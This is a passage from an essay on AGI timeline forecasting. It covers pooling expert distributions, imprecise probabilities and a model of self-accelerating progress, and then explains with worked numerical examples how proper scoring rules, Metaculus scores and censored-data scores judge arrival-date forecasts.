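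Both sides can have broad distributions and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about the chance of early arrival and the value of quick and slow projects. Suppose, as an invented example, that a quick project is worth 10 if AI arrives within five years and 4 if it doesn't, while a slow project is worth 1 if it does and 8 if it doesn't. With Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years, the slow project is worth 6.6 on average and the quick one 5.2. With a 50% chance, the quick project is worth 7 and the slow one 4.5. The quick project is better when the chance is above about 31%.

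Broad forecasts are also hard to explain. One reader had been telling friends "between 2030 and 2040", and most of them thought this was hopelessly vague, as Yaniv and Foster's results would suggest. Another reader suggested giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, which is still short enough to say aloud.

### How pooling makes a forecast wider

One way to combine forecasts is to mix them, which means averaging the probabilities they give each date. Ord thinks a reader could reasonably do this with the distributions of three experts who disagree.

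Suppose one expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 and another gives it 10%. The average is 45%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which are 4 to 1 and 1 to 9. Multiplying 4 by 1/9 and taking the square root gives odds of 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%. The two methods differ more when one expert is nearly certain. For chances of 50% and 0.1%, the average is 25% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3%.

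Averaging makes sense if we think one of the experts has the right model but don't know which. The average, weighted by how much we trust each expert, is then the overall probability. People defend the geometric mean of the odds when they think each expert has part of the evidence, because evidence multiplies odds. The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether we update the forecasts before or after combining them. If new evidence triples everyone's odds, the experts move to 92% and 25%, which combine to 67%. Tripling the odds of the earlier combined forecast of 40% also gives 67%.

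Averaging passes this test if we update the experts' weights as well as their forecasts. With the weights unchanged, the average of 92% and 25% is 59%, while tripling the odds of the earlier 45% gives 71%. But evidence for arrival by 2040 supports the expert who thought arrival likely, and giving that expert the right amount of extra weight raises the 59% to 71%.

The choice of method can matter a great deal for whole distributions. Suppose the two experts' distributions are bell curves with standard deviations of five years, the early expert's centred on the end of 2030 and the late expert's on the end of 2050.

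| Forecast | By end of 2035 | By end of 2045 | Between those dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early expert | 84% | 99.9% | 16% |
| Late expert | 0.1% | 16% | 16% |
| Average | 42% | 58% | 16% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8% | 92% | 84% |

The average of the two forecasts is much broader than either one. Its variance is the average of the experts' variances, 25, plus the variance of their central dates, 100. Its standard deviation is therefore about 11 years, and most of the variance comes from the experts' disagreement about the central date.

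The geometric mean of odds instead produces a narrow forecast centred on 2040, with 84% of the probability in a ten-year period that both experts considered unlikely. That might be reasonable if their errors were known to cancel, but it is a bad result if one expert believes AI is almost finished and the other believes it needs a new invention. Averaging their probabilities seems much safer for that kind of dispute.

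### When no single distribution seems justified

A pooled forecast is still a single distribution, and someone has to choose the weights. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni thinks people often can't justify such choices for AGI, and that when they can't, they should use imprecise probabilities, which means keeping a set of distributions.

DiGiovanni objects that forecasts are too precise, even when they are wide. A distribution can cover a century and still have a median of exactly 2038. If a forecaster has no good reason to prefer 40 or 50 as an input to a model, DiGiovanni would keep both, along with the numbers in between. The forecaster may still have good reason to reject some numbers, such as an AGI median of 2060, while being unable to choose between two earlier years.

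He set out this view in an online discussion of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, which used intuitive estimates for several inputs. One of the model's authors had told another critic that AGI is too important not to forecast, and that including all the relevant factors requires some intuitive estimates. The author concluded that forecasters should still make forecasts and publish their models, which at least makes the reasoning behind the estimates visible.

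DiGiovanni disagreed with that last step. He argued that an intuition is only as reliable as the process that produced it. He saw little reason to trust intuitions about AGI to the nearest few years, because forecasters get little feedback, the subject is unusually complex, and well-informed people still disagree. The author agreed that nobody could specify the inputs precisely, and valued the model mainly as a way to think about the problem. DiGiovanni replied that, if so, a single distribution could mislead readers, and a range of forecasts would be more transparent.

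Another participant objected that a range of probabilities doesn't give a median, and that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual questions. There is some support for this outside AI. When researchers rounded numerical forecasts about foreign policy to match common verbal categories, the forecasts consistently became less accurate, so the finer distinctions had contained real information. DiGiovanni answers that such records show only that people can be precise up to a point, in some fields. It is unclear how much of that precision carries over to AGI.

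In the earlier case of 70 years without success, the chance of arrival in the next ten years was 12.5% with a uniform prior for the rate and 6.5% with Jeffreys's prior. A forecaster who can't choose between them could report "6.5% to 12.5%". Suppose a project is worth funding only if the chance is above 10%. Equal weights on the two priors give 9.5%, so the forecaster would reject the project. Weights of 60% on the uniform prior and 40% on Jeffreys's give 10.1%, so the forecaster would fund it. DiGiovanni can fairly ask what justifies the extra ten points of weight on the uniform prior.

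But the forecaster still has to accept or reject the project, and the range alone isn't enough to decide. A defender of single probabilities can also point out that the two choices are worth almost the same when the probability is close to 10%, so a small error in the weights does little harm. The case for imprecision is stronger when the range is so wide that the best action at one end is very different from the best action at the other. Reporting both the range and the weights used for the decision would address much of what concerns each side.

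A model's distribution can also be too narrow because every run has the same structure. In the same discussion, a critic of the *AI 2027* model argued that two assumptions about accelerating progress almost completely determined its main result. The author thought that a more rigorous model would have reached similar conclusions, and noted that many of the simulations contained no rapid, software-driven take-off. Publishing the results with each assumption removed would have shown readers how much depended on it.

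### When getting closer does not help

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which it is only partly true that forecasts become more precise as the event approaches. The paper also mentions a famous forecast from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a smooth curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A curve of this kind gives one date rather than a range.

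Li and colleagues instead treat AI progress as a series of separate improvements that arrive at random. Each one multiplies the capability of AI by the same factor, and better AI then finds the next improvement sooner. If the first improvement has an average wait of w, and each improvement makes later ones arrive ρ times as fast, the total time until capability becomes infinite is

w × (e₀ + e₁/ρ + e₂/ρ² + …),

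where the e's are independent random waits with an average of one. After any number of improvements, the remaining series is the same as the original, except that w is smaller. The remaining time therefore always has a distribution of the same shape. Its standard deviation, divided by its mean, is always √((ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1)).

In one illustration, each improvement doubles capability, the next doubling takes 4.5 months on average, and ρ is about 1.31. The expected remaining time is 19 months, with a 90% range of 9.7 to 31.9 months. Once doublings take 0.45 months on average, the expected remaining time is 1.9 months and the 90% range is about 1.0 to 3.2 months. The range is ten times narrower in months, but its upper end is still more than three times its lower end.

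A forecast should be wider when progress comes in larger improvements. If each improvement adds 1% to capability, the 90% range is 15.5 to 17.9 months. If each multiplies capability by ten, and progress starts at the same overall pace, the range is 6.9 to 57 months. The second range is wider because a few long random waits don't average out the way many short ones do.

These results assume that the forecaster knows how strongly progress feeds on itself. Li and colleagues also treat that strength as uncertain. In the cases where capability becomes infinite, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 7% chance that it exceeds ten years. The mean wait is infinite, even though every wait in these cases is finite, because the feedback might be only just strong enough to make capability infinite, and the wait could then be arbitrarily long.

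The model also assumes that improvements are independent, that none makes AI worse, that the strength of the feedback stays constant, and that computing power and data impose no separate limits. Li and colleagues say their figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI. The equations break down when capability becomes infinite, so that point doesn't correspond to AGI or any other milestone. In a related version of the model, capability never becomes infinite if there is any fixed delay before an improvement can speed up research.

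If AI did progress in this way, it would make more sense to tie plans to the current pace of improvement than to a calendar date. In the doubling example, a response that takes 12 months to prepare has a 95% chance of being ready in time only if work begins while doublings still take at least 5.6 months on average. If work begins when they take 4.5 months on average, there is a 14% chance that the response will be too late.

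## Scoring forecasts once the date is known

Once a technology has arrived, the simplest way to score forecasts of its date is to check whether the date fell inside each forecaster's window. This method rewards wide windows, and a forecast of "some time after today" always passes. Asking everyone for a 90% window doesn't fix this when there is only one event, because a forecaster can call an endless window a 90% one.

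Another method ranks forecasters by how far their medians are from the actual arrival date. For example, three forecasters might all give the middle of 2040 as their median. The first is almost certain of 2039 to 2041, the second spreads the probability evenly over 2030 to 2050, and the third puts half of it before 2032 and half after 2048. If the technology arrives in mid-2043, all three medians are off by three years, so the forecasters tie, although only the second gave that year a serious chance. This method gives forecasters a reason to report their true median, but no reason to report the rest of their distribution honestly.

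### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write this as

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

where S(P, Q) is the average penalty expected by someone who believes Q and reports P. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P is the same as Q, so that any other report has a worse expected score.

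Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a rule that gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to what happened. Someone who thinks a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six would average 0.72 by reporting 17%, but 0.80 by reporting 5%.

Giving credit for near misses can have the same effect. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that the US flu forecasting challenge used until its 2018/2019 edition. The score was the logarithm of the total probability a forecast gave to values within a certain distance of the outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks arrival is equally likely in each of three successive years, and the rule counts probability up to one year away. An honest report scores −0.27 on average, because the rule leaves out a third of the probability whenever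 arrival comes in the first or last year. The forecaster would do better by claiming to be certain of the middle year, which always scores zero, the highest possible score.

Four proper scoring rules are useful for arrival dates. In the formulas, y is the date the technology arrived, f is the forecast's density and F is its cumulative distribution function.

The **logarithmic score** is ln f(y), where f is the forecast's probability density and y is the actual date, so only the density at that date counts. For a yes/no question, the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher is better, and a forecast that gave the outcome no chance scores minus infinity.

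The **Brier score** for a yes/no event, such as arrival by 2035, is (p − o)², where p is the probability given to the event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

The **continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)** is ∫(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, where F(x) is the forecast probability of arrival by date x and y is the actual arrival date. The term 1{y ≤ x} is 0 before the arrival and 1 from then on, so the CRPS is the Brier score for "has it arrived by date x?", added up over every x. Lower is better, and the score is in years if the dates are in years. For a forecast that names a single date with certainty, the CRPS is the gap between that date and the actual arrival date.

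The **interval score** for a forecast that the technology will arrive between dates l and u is (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the actual date, y, falls outside the interval). The interval has a stated probability of 1 − α, with α/2 left on each side. Lower scores are better. The score for an 80% interval is its width in years plus ten for every year by which the date misses it. An interval with no end has an infinite score.

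Forecasters of AGI often publish only a few percentiles, which is not enough for a log score. The interval score needs just two. In October 2026, the middle half of Metaculus's forecast for the first general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. If the arrival fell within that interval, the forecast would score the interval's width, about 8.6 years. A 50% interval adds a penalty of 4 for each year by which it misses, so an arrival in October 2040, four years late, would score 8.6 + 4 × 4, or 24.6. Bracher and colleagues show that a suitably weighted average of the scores for many intervals, together with the median's absolute error, comes close to the CRPS.

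### A precise forecast against a broad one

Suppose a technology is certain to arrive within the next 100 years. A precise forecast spreads 90% of its probability evenly over five of those years and 10% evenly over the other 95. A broad forecast gives each year 1%.

The broad forecast gives every year 1%. The precise one gives 18% to each year in its window and about 0.105% to each of the others. If the technology arrives inside the window, the precise forecast's log score is therefore better by ln 18, or 2.89. If it arrives outside, the precise forecast does worse by ln 9.5, or 2.25. When the true chance of the window is q, the average difference is

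2.89q − 2.25(1 − q),

which is positive when q is more than about 44%. So a forecaster who says 90% can be badly overconfident and still beat the uniform forecast on average. If the true chance is 60%, the precise forecast gains an average of 0.83, although a forecast of 60% would gain more.

These differences are the logarithms of Bayes factors. A hit favours the precise forecast by a factor of 18, and a miss favours the broad one by a factor of 9.5. Du (2020) notes in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that the logarithmic score is the only rule that agrees with Bayesian inference in this way. Measured in bits, the score rises by one for each doubling of the probability given to the outcome, so a hit gives the precise forecast a lead of 4.2 bits.

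#### What a near miss costs

The log score is the same whether the date misses the window by two years or by 75, but CRPS depends on the distance, so we have to specify where the window is. In the table, the window is between 10 and 15 years from the start of the century, and the interval score uses 80% intervals.

| Arrival, in years from the start | Log score, precise minus broad | CRPS, precise | CRPS, broad | Interval score, precise | Interval score, broad |
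|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 (in the window) | +2.89 | 0.7 | 22.4 | 4 | 80 |
| 17 (two years late) | −2.25 | 3.3 | 19.2 | 25 | 80 |
| 25 (ten years late) | −2.25 | 9.9 | 14.6 | 105 | 80 |
| 50 | −2.25 | 31.7 | 8.3 | 355 | 80 |
| 90 | −2.25 | 69.1 | 24.3 | 755 | 80 |

When the technology arrives two years late, in year 17, the precise forecast has a worse log score than the broad one but a much better CRPS. It gave a 91% chance of arrival by year 15, so it was badly wrong for only two years, and each year of delay adds about 0.8 to its CRPS penalty. The broad forecast gave only a 17% chance of arrival by year 17, and its cumulative curve still leaves a substantial chance of no arrival for decades after that. The precise forecast has the better CRPS for any arrival in the first 28 years, although its window covers only five of them.

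If misses are spread evenly over the other 95 years, the precise forecast has the better expected CRPS when the true chance that the date falls in its window exceeds 47.5%, halfway between the 5% and 90% that the two forecasts give the window. This threshold is close to the log score's 44%, but it depends much more than the log score's does on where the misses fall. If every miss were two years late, the precise forecast would have the better expected CRPS even if the date never fell in its window.

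### Which rule to use

Proper scoring rules can disagree because they guarantee only that the true distribution scores best on average. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two such rules may rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and they consider this unavoidable.

Du gives an example that matters for anyone comparing precise and broad forecasts. The true distribution is a bell curve, and two forecasters have the right centre but the wrong width, one by making the curve too wide and the other by making it too narrow. If the true standard deviation is ten years and they say 20 and 5, the wide forecast does better on the log score, by an average of 0.49. On CRPS, the narrow forecast has an average penalty of 6.1 years and the wide one 6.6. With these rules, the choice between excessive caution and excessive confidence depends on the score. (Du warns that the log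 score doesn't always prefer the wider forecast.)

CRPS can give credit for probability placed near the outcome, but it can also reward a forecast for a date it ruled out. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) explains that when two forecasters give the outcome the same probability, the one who put high probability on distant events gets the worse CRPS. Du shows that a forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome is at its median, even if it gave no probability to dates near the median.

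This can easily happen with AGI. Suppose one forecaster thinks current methods will either succeed within 10 years or fail, in which case AGI will arrive 40 to 50 years from now, and gives each possibility half the probability. A second forecaster uses the same split but puts both periods 20 years later, at 20 to 30 and 60 to 70 years from now. If AGI arrives in 25 years, the second forecaster gave that year 5% and the first gave it 0%. Yet the first has the better (lower) CRPS, 9.2 compared with 10.4. The first forecaster would get a worse score if AGI arrived in five years, in the middle of their earlier period.

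There is still a reasonable case for scoring forecasts by their distance from the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190. The first had a mean of 60, and the second had a mean of 80 with less spread. The first gets a slightly better log score because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second gets a better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better. If the count were hospital beds needed, a planner preparing for each forecast's 95th percentile would have had 118 beds with the first and 128 with the second, so the second would have been more useful.

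For arrival dates, I would use the log score to decide which forecast the evidence favours, and CRPS when the harm from an error grows with the number of years the forecast is off. Forecasters should agree on the rule before the technology arrives, because in the example above, anyone who waited until year 17 to choose it could make either forecast win.

#### Calendar years or the logarithm of the wait

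CRPS also depends on how we measure time. A two-year error seems worse when a technology arrives in three years than when it arrives in 50, so one might score the logarithm of the waiting time instead of the date.

Measuring the wait on a log scale doesn't change how the log score compares two forecasts. If f(t) is a forecast's density for the wait t, its density for ln t is t × f(t). The change of scale therefore multiplies both forecasts' densities at the actual date by the same t, which cancels in their ratio. Du proves the same result for any smooth one-to-one change of scale.

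The CRPS comparison can reverse when the wait is scored on a logarithmic scale instead of in calendar years. If the technology in our example arrives after 25 years, the precise forecast wins in calendar years, 9.9 to 14.6, but the broad forecast wins on the logarithmic scale, 0.39 to 0.53. The logarithmic scale penalizes an arrival at twice the expected wait as much as one at half of it. It therefore penalizes the precise forecast more, since its expected wait was about 12.5 years, and penalizes the broad forecast's later dates less. For arrivals between about 22.4 and 28.5 years, the winner depends on the scale.

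Either a logarithmic or a linear scale can be appropriate. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) uses the logarithm of the number of cases, partly to stop extreme forecasts during exponential growth from dominating the results. A government planning a ten-year programme would probably care about errors in calendar years.

### Why a good Brier score may mean little

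A forecaster can get a good (low) Brier score by answering easy questions. If an event has a 2% chance of happening within a year, someone who correctly says 2% will average about 0.02. Someone who correctly gives even odds on arrival within 15 years will average 0.25, more than 12 times as high, though both know the exact probability. The difference between the scores mainly reflects the questions' time windows and base rates.

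A common remedy is a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's penalty to the penalty of a simple baseline forecast. A perfect forecaster gets 100%, and one who only matches the baseline gets zero. To score AGI forecasts this way, we need a prior that represents what a forecaster with no skill would have said.

The table scores a hypothetical forecast, made at the end of 2026, that gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. The baselines for comparison are a 50% chance, the rule t/(T + t) counted from 1956, and Davidson's calendar-year formula with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

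| Baseline | Skill if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2036 | Skill if it has |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | −224% |
| 12.5% | 36% | −6% |
| 2.6% | Below −1,300% | 15% |

The same forecast can look excellent or terrible after the same outcome, depending on the baseline used to compute its skill score. The choice of baseline doesn't change the ranking of two forecasters who answered the same question, because they share a baseline. It causes problems when we use skill scores to judge how good someone is in absolute terms, or to compare people who answered different questions.

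*Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* used Laplace's rule as a baseline, applying it to the results of earlier questions in each category. Over all the yes/no questions studied, the baseline had a Brier score of 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, while Metaculus's community scored 0.127. On AI questions, the baseline scored 0.248, again close to 0.25, and the community scored 0.210. AGI has no such past results to which the rule could be applied.

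### Metaculus's rules for dates

On a date question, Metaculus asks forecasters to spread their probability over a range of dates. If the range has an open end, they can also put probability beyond it. The question resolves to a date, or to "later than" the last date in the range. All dates are in Coordinated Universal Time, and if only the day of arrival is known, the question normally resolves to noon on that day.

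Metaculus bases its scores on the log score, after adding a small flat amount to every density to prevent extreme results. If the date falls outside the question's range, Metaculus scores the forecast as a yes/no question about whether that would happen. So if the range ends in 2100, a forecaster who put 40% on later dates gets the same score whether they meant 2101 or never.

The Baseline score compares the forecast with a flat one. Metaculus gives the formula for dates and other continuous quantities as

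100 × (ln f(y) − ln b)/2,

where the range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The baseline density b is 1 if both ends are closed. Each open end takes 5% of the baseline's probability, so b is 0.95 with one open end and 0.9 with two. With a closed range of a century, the precise forecast in our example gets about +145 for a hit and −113 for a miss, and the broad forecast always gets zero.

The baseline is thus the uniform prior on the date, with cut-offs set by the question writer. If the writer had made the range 150 years and neither forecaster had assigned any probability to the last 50, both would score about 20 points more with the same beliefs and outcome, and the gap between them would not change. Metaculus asks writers, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, to cover most possible outcomes but avoid excessively wide ranges, which reduces the problem but does not remove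 it. Metaculus also permits logarithmic scales, according to *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, and a forecast that is flat on such a scale is a log-uniform prior.

The Peer score uses the other forecasters as the baseline. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, so all the forecasters' scores add up to zero. With only our two forecasters, the precise one would get +289 for a hit and −225 for a miss. A poor forecast can still get a positive Peer score if the others were worse.

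#### Scores over the life of a question

People can revise their forecasts, so Metaculus averages each person's score over the time the question was scheduled to be open. The score is zero for any time before their first forecast or after an early resolution. Someone whose forecast scores +145 at every moment until the technology arrives gets about +36 if it arrives 10 years into a 40-year question.

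This removes a way to cheat, though it seems unfair to people who were right. Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of losing their job this week and, if they keep it, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast for losing it this year is 24% now and 5% from next week if Alex still has the job. Alex could instead forecast 99% for the first week, knowing that only a "yes" can end the question early. Without the zeros, the honest strategy has an expected Baseline score of +36 and the dishonest one +68. With the zeros, the expected scores are +56 for the honest strategy and +48 for the dishonest one. Questions about whether AGI will arrive by a certain date can also resolve early only if the answer is "yes".

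#### A reversal that was not one

Metaculus analysed two series of forecasts on its resolved AI questions. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records and then makes the result more extreme, to correct for biases. On 88 questions about continuous quantities, including dates, the Community Prediction had the better CRPS, 0.096 to 0.103. (A flat forecast scored 0.172.)

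The Community Prediction led on both proper scoring rules, narrowly on CRPS and more clearly on the log score. A reader commented that the log score put the two series in the opposite order, but the reader had assumed that a lower log score was better. On the site's track record page, higher was better. Metaculus explained that the community had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst, and making those forecasts more extreme had made them even worse. The log score penalizes such mistakes more heavily than CRPS does.

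The order reversed on 64 yes/no questions, where the Metaculus Prediction had a better Brier score than the community, 0.182 to 0.207. Since the questions were different, this doesn't show that the Brier score and CRPS disagree. The more extreme forecasts may have suited one set of questions and not the other, or the reversal may be chance. Metaculus calculated that even if the community's probabilities had been perfectly calibrated, they would have scored worse than 0.207 on those questions nearly a quarter of the time.

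### How much one arrival can show

If 64 questions leave that much to chance, one arrival can provide very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. The factor of 18 in the worked example came from comparing two extremely different forecasts. When forecasters are closer together, the evidence builds up slowly. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives 60% to each of many independent yes/no questions and another always says 50%. The first gains an average of only 0.02 per question on the log score, so we should expect to need about 150 questions to reach a Bayes factor of 20 in that forecaster's favour.

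Real comparisons are often just as slow. In late 2024, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the best of 44 AI forecasting bots on 122 questions. The professionals did better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

More questions about AI would help, but less than the same number of independent questions would. The dates of weakly general AI, general AI and superintelligence all depend on how fast AI improves, so a forecaster who is right about all three may have made only one good judgement. Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking and beyond* says that correlations between questions are a problem for any comparison of forecasters, and that there is no standard way to compare them.

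A single arrival can still be strong evidence against a particular forecast. If AGI arrives in 2035, someone who gave it a 10% chance of arriving by then will have assigned 100 times as much probability to what happened as someone who gave it 0.1%. But the person who said 10% also thought it unlikely, and we can't tell from one arrival whether their 10% was well judged or should have been 3% or 30%.

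## Scoring forecasts while the event has not happened

Forecasters of AGI may wait decades for an arrival date to score their forecasts against. Until then, the only result is that AGI hasn't arrived yet. Statisticians call such a result right-censored, meaning that the event hasn't happened by a certain date and we don't know when, or whether, it will. For example, a patient who is still alive when a drug trial ends has a right-censored survival time. AGI's absence so far is still evidence, because forecasters gave different probabilities to AGI not arriving by now.

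### What a quiet period can show

Suppose Iris gave a technology a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date, Tom gave it 10%, and the date passes without it. Iris had given non-arrival a 50% chance and Tom had given it 90%, so the Bayes factor is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, in Tom's favour. Someone who trusted the two forecasts equally beforehand should now give Tom's a 64% probability.

A factor of 1.8 in Tom's favour is weak evidence. Even a forecaster who had ruled out arrival by that date would have gained only a factor of 2 over Iris, while an arrival would have favoured Iris over Tom by a factor of 5. Comparing the two forecasts every year doesn't strengthen the evidence, because the yearly factors multiply to the same 1.8.

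Discrediting a forecaster can take decades. If one person expects a 10% chance of arrival each year and another expects 2%, each year without an arrival multiplies the odds in favour of the second forecaster by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. It would take about 35 years for the odds to shift by a factor of 20.

The factor of 1.8 is even weaker evidence about later dates. It depends only on the probability each forecaster gave to arrival by the date of the check, so Tom would have scored the same whether he had put his other 90% on the following year or on "never". We can use the factor to judge forecasts for later dates only if we assume that a forecaster's early and late probabilities come from the same view of the technology.

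Suppose we do assume that, and that Iris had given an 80% chance of arrival by ten years after the check date, while Tom had given 30%. Now that the check date has passed without arrival, Iris's forecast implies a 60% chance for those ten years and Tom's implies 22%. Someone who still trusted them equally would estimate 41%. Shifting trust towards Tom by the factor of 1.8 lowers the estimate to 36%.

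### Scoring only the events that have happened

When forecasts cover many technologies, scoring only the ones that have arrived can give badly misleading results. Researchers who evaluate flood and wind forecasts showed this in a simulation with 10,000 events and five forecasters. Lucy, Muli and Hannah forecast honestly, with a little, a moderate amount and a lot of information respectively. Penny and Omar also have useful information, but Penny expects events too early and Omar expects them too late.

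The table gives their average penalties, so lower is better. The second column uses ordinary CRPS but includes only the about 21% of events that happened within four months. The other columns include every event but count time only up to six or twelve months.

| Forecaster | CRPS, only events in the first 4 months | CRPS stopped at 6 months | CRPS stopped at 12 months | Log penalty stopped at 12 months |
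|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy (honest, little information) | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 | 2.243 |
| Muli (honest, moderate information) | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 | 1.827 |
| Hannah (honest, most information) | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 | 0.969 |
| Penny (too early) | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 | 1.260 |
| Omar (too late) | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 | 1.397 |

Scoring only the events that had happened put Penny first, ahead of Hannah, who knew more and reported it honestly. This method never penalises a forecaster for expecting an event that hasn't happened. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance of happening within four months would do best to claim 100%, since the forecast counts only if the event happens in time. A ranking of technology forecasters that left out technologies yet to arrive would reward people who always predict that a technology will arrive soon.

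The repair is to include every event but count only the time up to the check. If τ is the date of the check, the threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, taken from 0 to τ.

If nothing has arrived by τ, the term 1{y ≤ x} is zero throughout, and the penalty is F(x)² added up over the wait so far. The matching log score is ln f(y) if the event happened before τ and ln(1 − F(τ)) if it didn't. (The table reverses the sign to make it a penalty.) Iris's and Tom's log scores differ by ln 1.8.

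Both rules are proper in a limited sense. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities for the period before τ, but can report anything about later dates without affecting the score. Hannah comes first under both rules at six and twelve months.

Penny still beats Muli in every column, although Muli is honest and Penny is biased. A proper rule doesn't guarantee that an honest but broad forecast will beat a biased one based on better information. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster is unbiased, and a biased forecaster may still be worth consulting.

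The ranking can also change as the wait goes on, so an early lead may show only that a forecaster is good at the early part of the wait. Omar has a better CRPS than Muli at six months and a slightly worse one at twelve. Omar's information is most useful for events that come soon, and his forecasts are better for anyone who needs to know whether the event will happen within about six months, while Muli's are better beyond seven months.

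#### The precise and broad forecasts, before any arrival

We can apply the stopped scores to the two forecasts from the previous section. The precise forecast put 90% of its probability on years 10 to 15 of a century, and the broad one gave each year 1%.

| Years without an arrival | Bayes factor | CRPS so far, precise | CRPS so far, broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 for the precise forecast | 0.0004 | 0.03 |
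| 12.5 | 1.6 for the broad forecast | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 9.5 for the broad forecast | 1.4 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 9.5 for the broad forecast | 22.7 | 2.1 |

The first ten years without an arrival slightly favour the precise forecast, because it predicted no arrival then. Over the next five, it falls behind by a factor of 9.5, the full penalty for a miss, so the miss is clear before the technology arrives. After that the Bayes factor stops changing, since both forecasts spread their remaining probability evenly over the same years. The precise forecast's CRPS keeps getting worse by more than 0.8 a year, even though further waiting provides no new evidence about which forecast is better.

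#### Medians work, but means do not

Many forecasters publish only a median. To score a median before the event has happened, we replace any date later than the scoring date, forecast or actual, with the scoring date. If AGI hasn't arrived by a scoring date at the end of 2036, a median of the end of 2030 gets a penalty of six years, while medians of 2040 and 2090 both get zero. The same method works for other percentiles and for intervals between them.

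The flood and wind researchers proved that no rule can do this for means. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance of arrival in year 2 and 30% in year 12, and another gives 70% to year 2 and 30% to year 20. Their means are 5 and 7.4 years. If we check at year 10, the two forecasts give the same probability to everything we could have seen by then. Any report that maximizes the first forecaster's expected score therefore also maximizes the second's, so the rule can't reward both for reporting their own means. The medians don't cause this problem because both are year 2.

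Scoring forecasters by their means requires care even when every date is known, because using medians instead can reverse the ranking. In the simulation, Penny's mean was closer to the actual date than Hannah's (a distance of 0.706 against 0.729), but Hannah's median was closer than Penny's (0.686 against 0.754).

#### When the event may never happen

The stopped scores also work for events that may never happen. We can treat "never" as an infinitely late date, which falls after any check, so a forecast with 20% on "never" needs no special handling. However, as with Tom's other 90%, probability on "never" is scored the same as probability on "later" until the event happens.

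The method also works for forecasts that stop at a horizon. The researchers compared two systems that predict when Australian rivers will reach flood level over the next seven days. On more than 81% of the 665 occasions when forecasts were issued, the water did not reach even the minor flood level within the seven days. The researchers could still show that one system was better, with an average penalty of 3.3 hours compared with 3.7 for the other. But they had hundreds of forecasts, whereas AGI can arrive for the first time only once.

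### The dispute over survival scores

Medical statisticians have faced this problem for longer, and several of the scores they use turned out to be flawed. One is the Survival-CRPS, which machine-learning researchers proposed in 2020 and believed was proper. It uses the full CRPS if the event has happened, and only the CRPS up to the time of the check if it hasn't.

The mismatch gives forecasters a reason to lie. Suppose someone gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving in year 5 and an 80% chance of arriving in year 50, and we check at year 10. An honest report has an expected penalty of 5.92. Moving the 80% from year 50 to just after year 10 cuts it to 0.80. The penalty stays the same if the technology hasn't arrived by year 10, but falls if it arrived in year 5, because the forecast then looks much closer. Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, both reports have an expected penalty of 0.80.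 In the simulation, the Survival-CRPS again ranked Penny ahead of Hannah.

In *Examining properness in the external validation of survival models*, Sonabend, Zobolas and colleagues (2024) prove that the Survival-CRPS is improper. They also claim that the integrated survival Brier score, the most common score of this kind, is improper. This score gives extra weight to some patients to make up for others who dropped out of the study. Earlier researchers had claimed that it was proper when patients drop out for reasons unrelated to their survival.

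Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, conclude instead that the weighted Brier score is proper if the weights are correct. Their general method is to censor the forecast in the same way as the data and then apply an ordinary proper score. When observation could have ended at various times, they average over those times. For a single check date, this gives the weighted Brier score, apart from a constant factor. The algebra supports their conclusion, since with the correct weights the patients who dropped out cancel out of the expected score. In practice researchers have to estimate the weights, and Jonkers and colleagues find that calculating them from the forecast under test can rank the wrong forecaster first.

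The choice of score may matter less than the dispute suggests. Sonabend and colleagues found no major difference, in simulated or real data, between the version of the Brier score they consider improper and a proper one. They still recommend proper scores, because automated tuning can exploit small faults in a score.

Weights are not a problem when we score forecasts for AGI alone, because all the forecasts are checked on the same known date. They would be a problem if we scored forecasts for a hundred technologies and some of the projects had shut down. Funders tend to abandon projects that look hopeless, so the reason we stopped observing them would be related to when they would have succeeded. None of these weighting methods can correct for this without more information.

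### When nobody settles up

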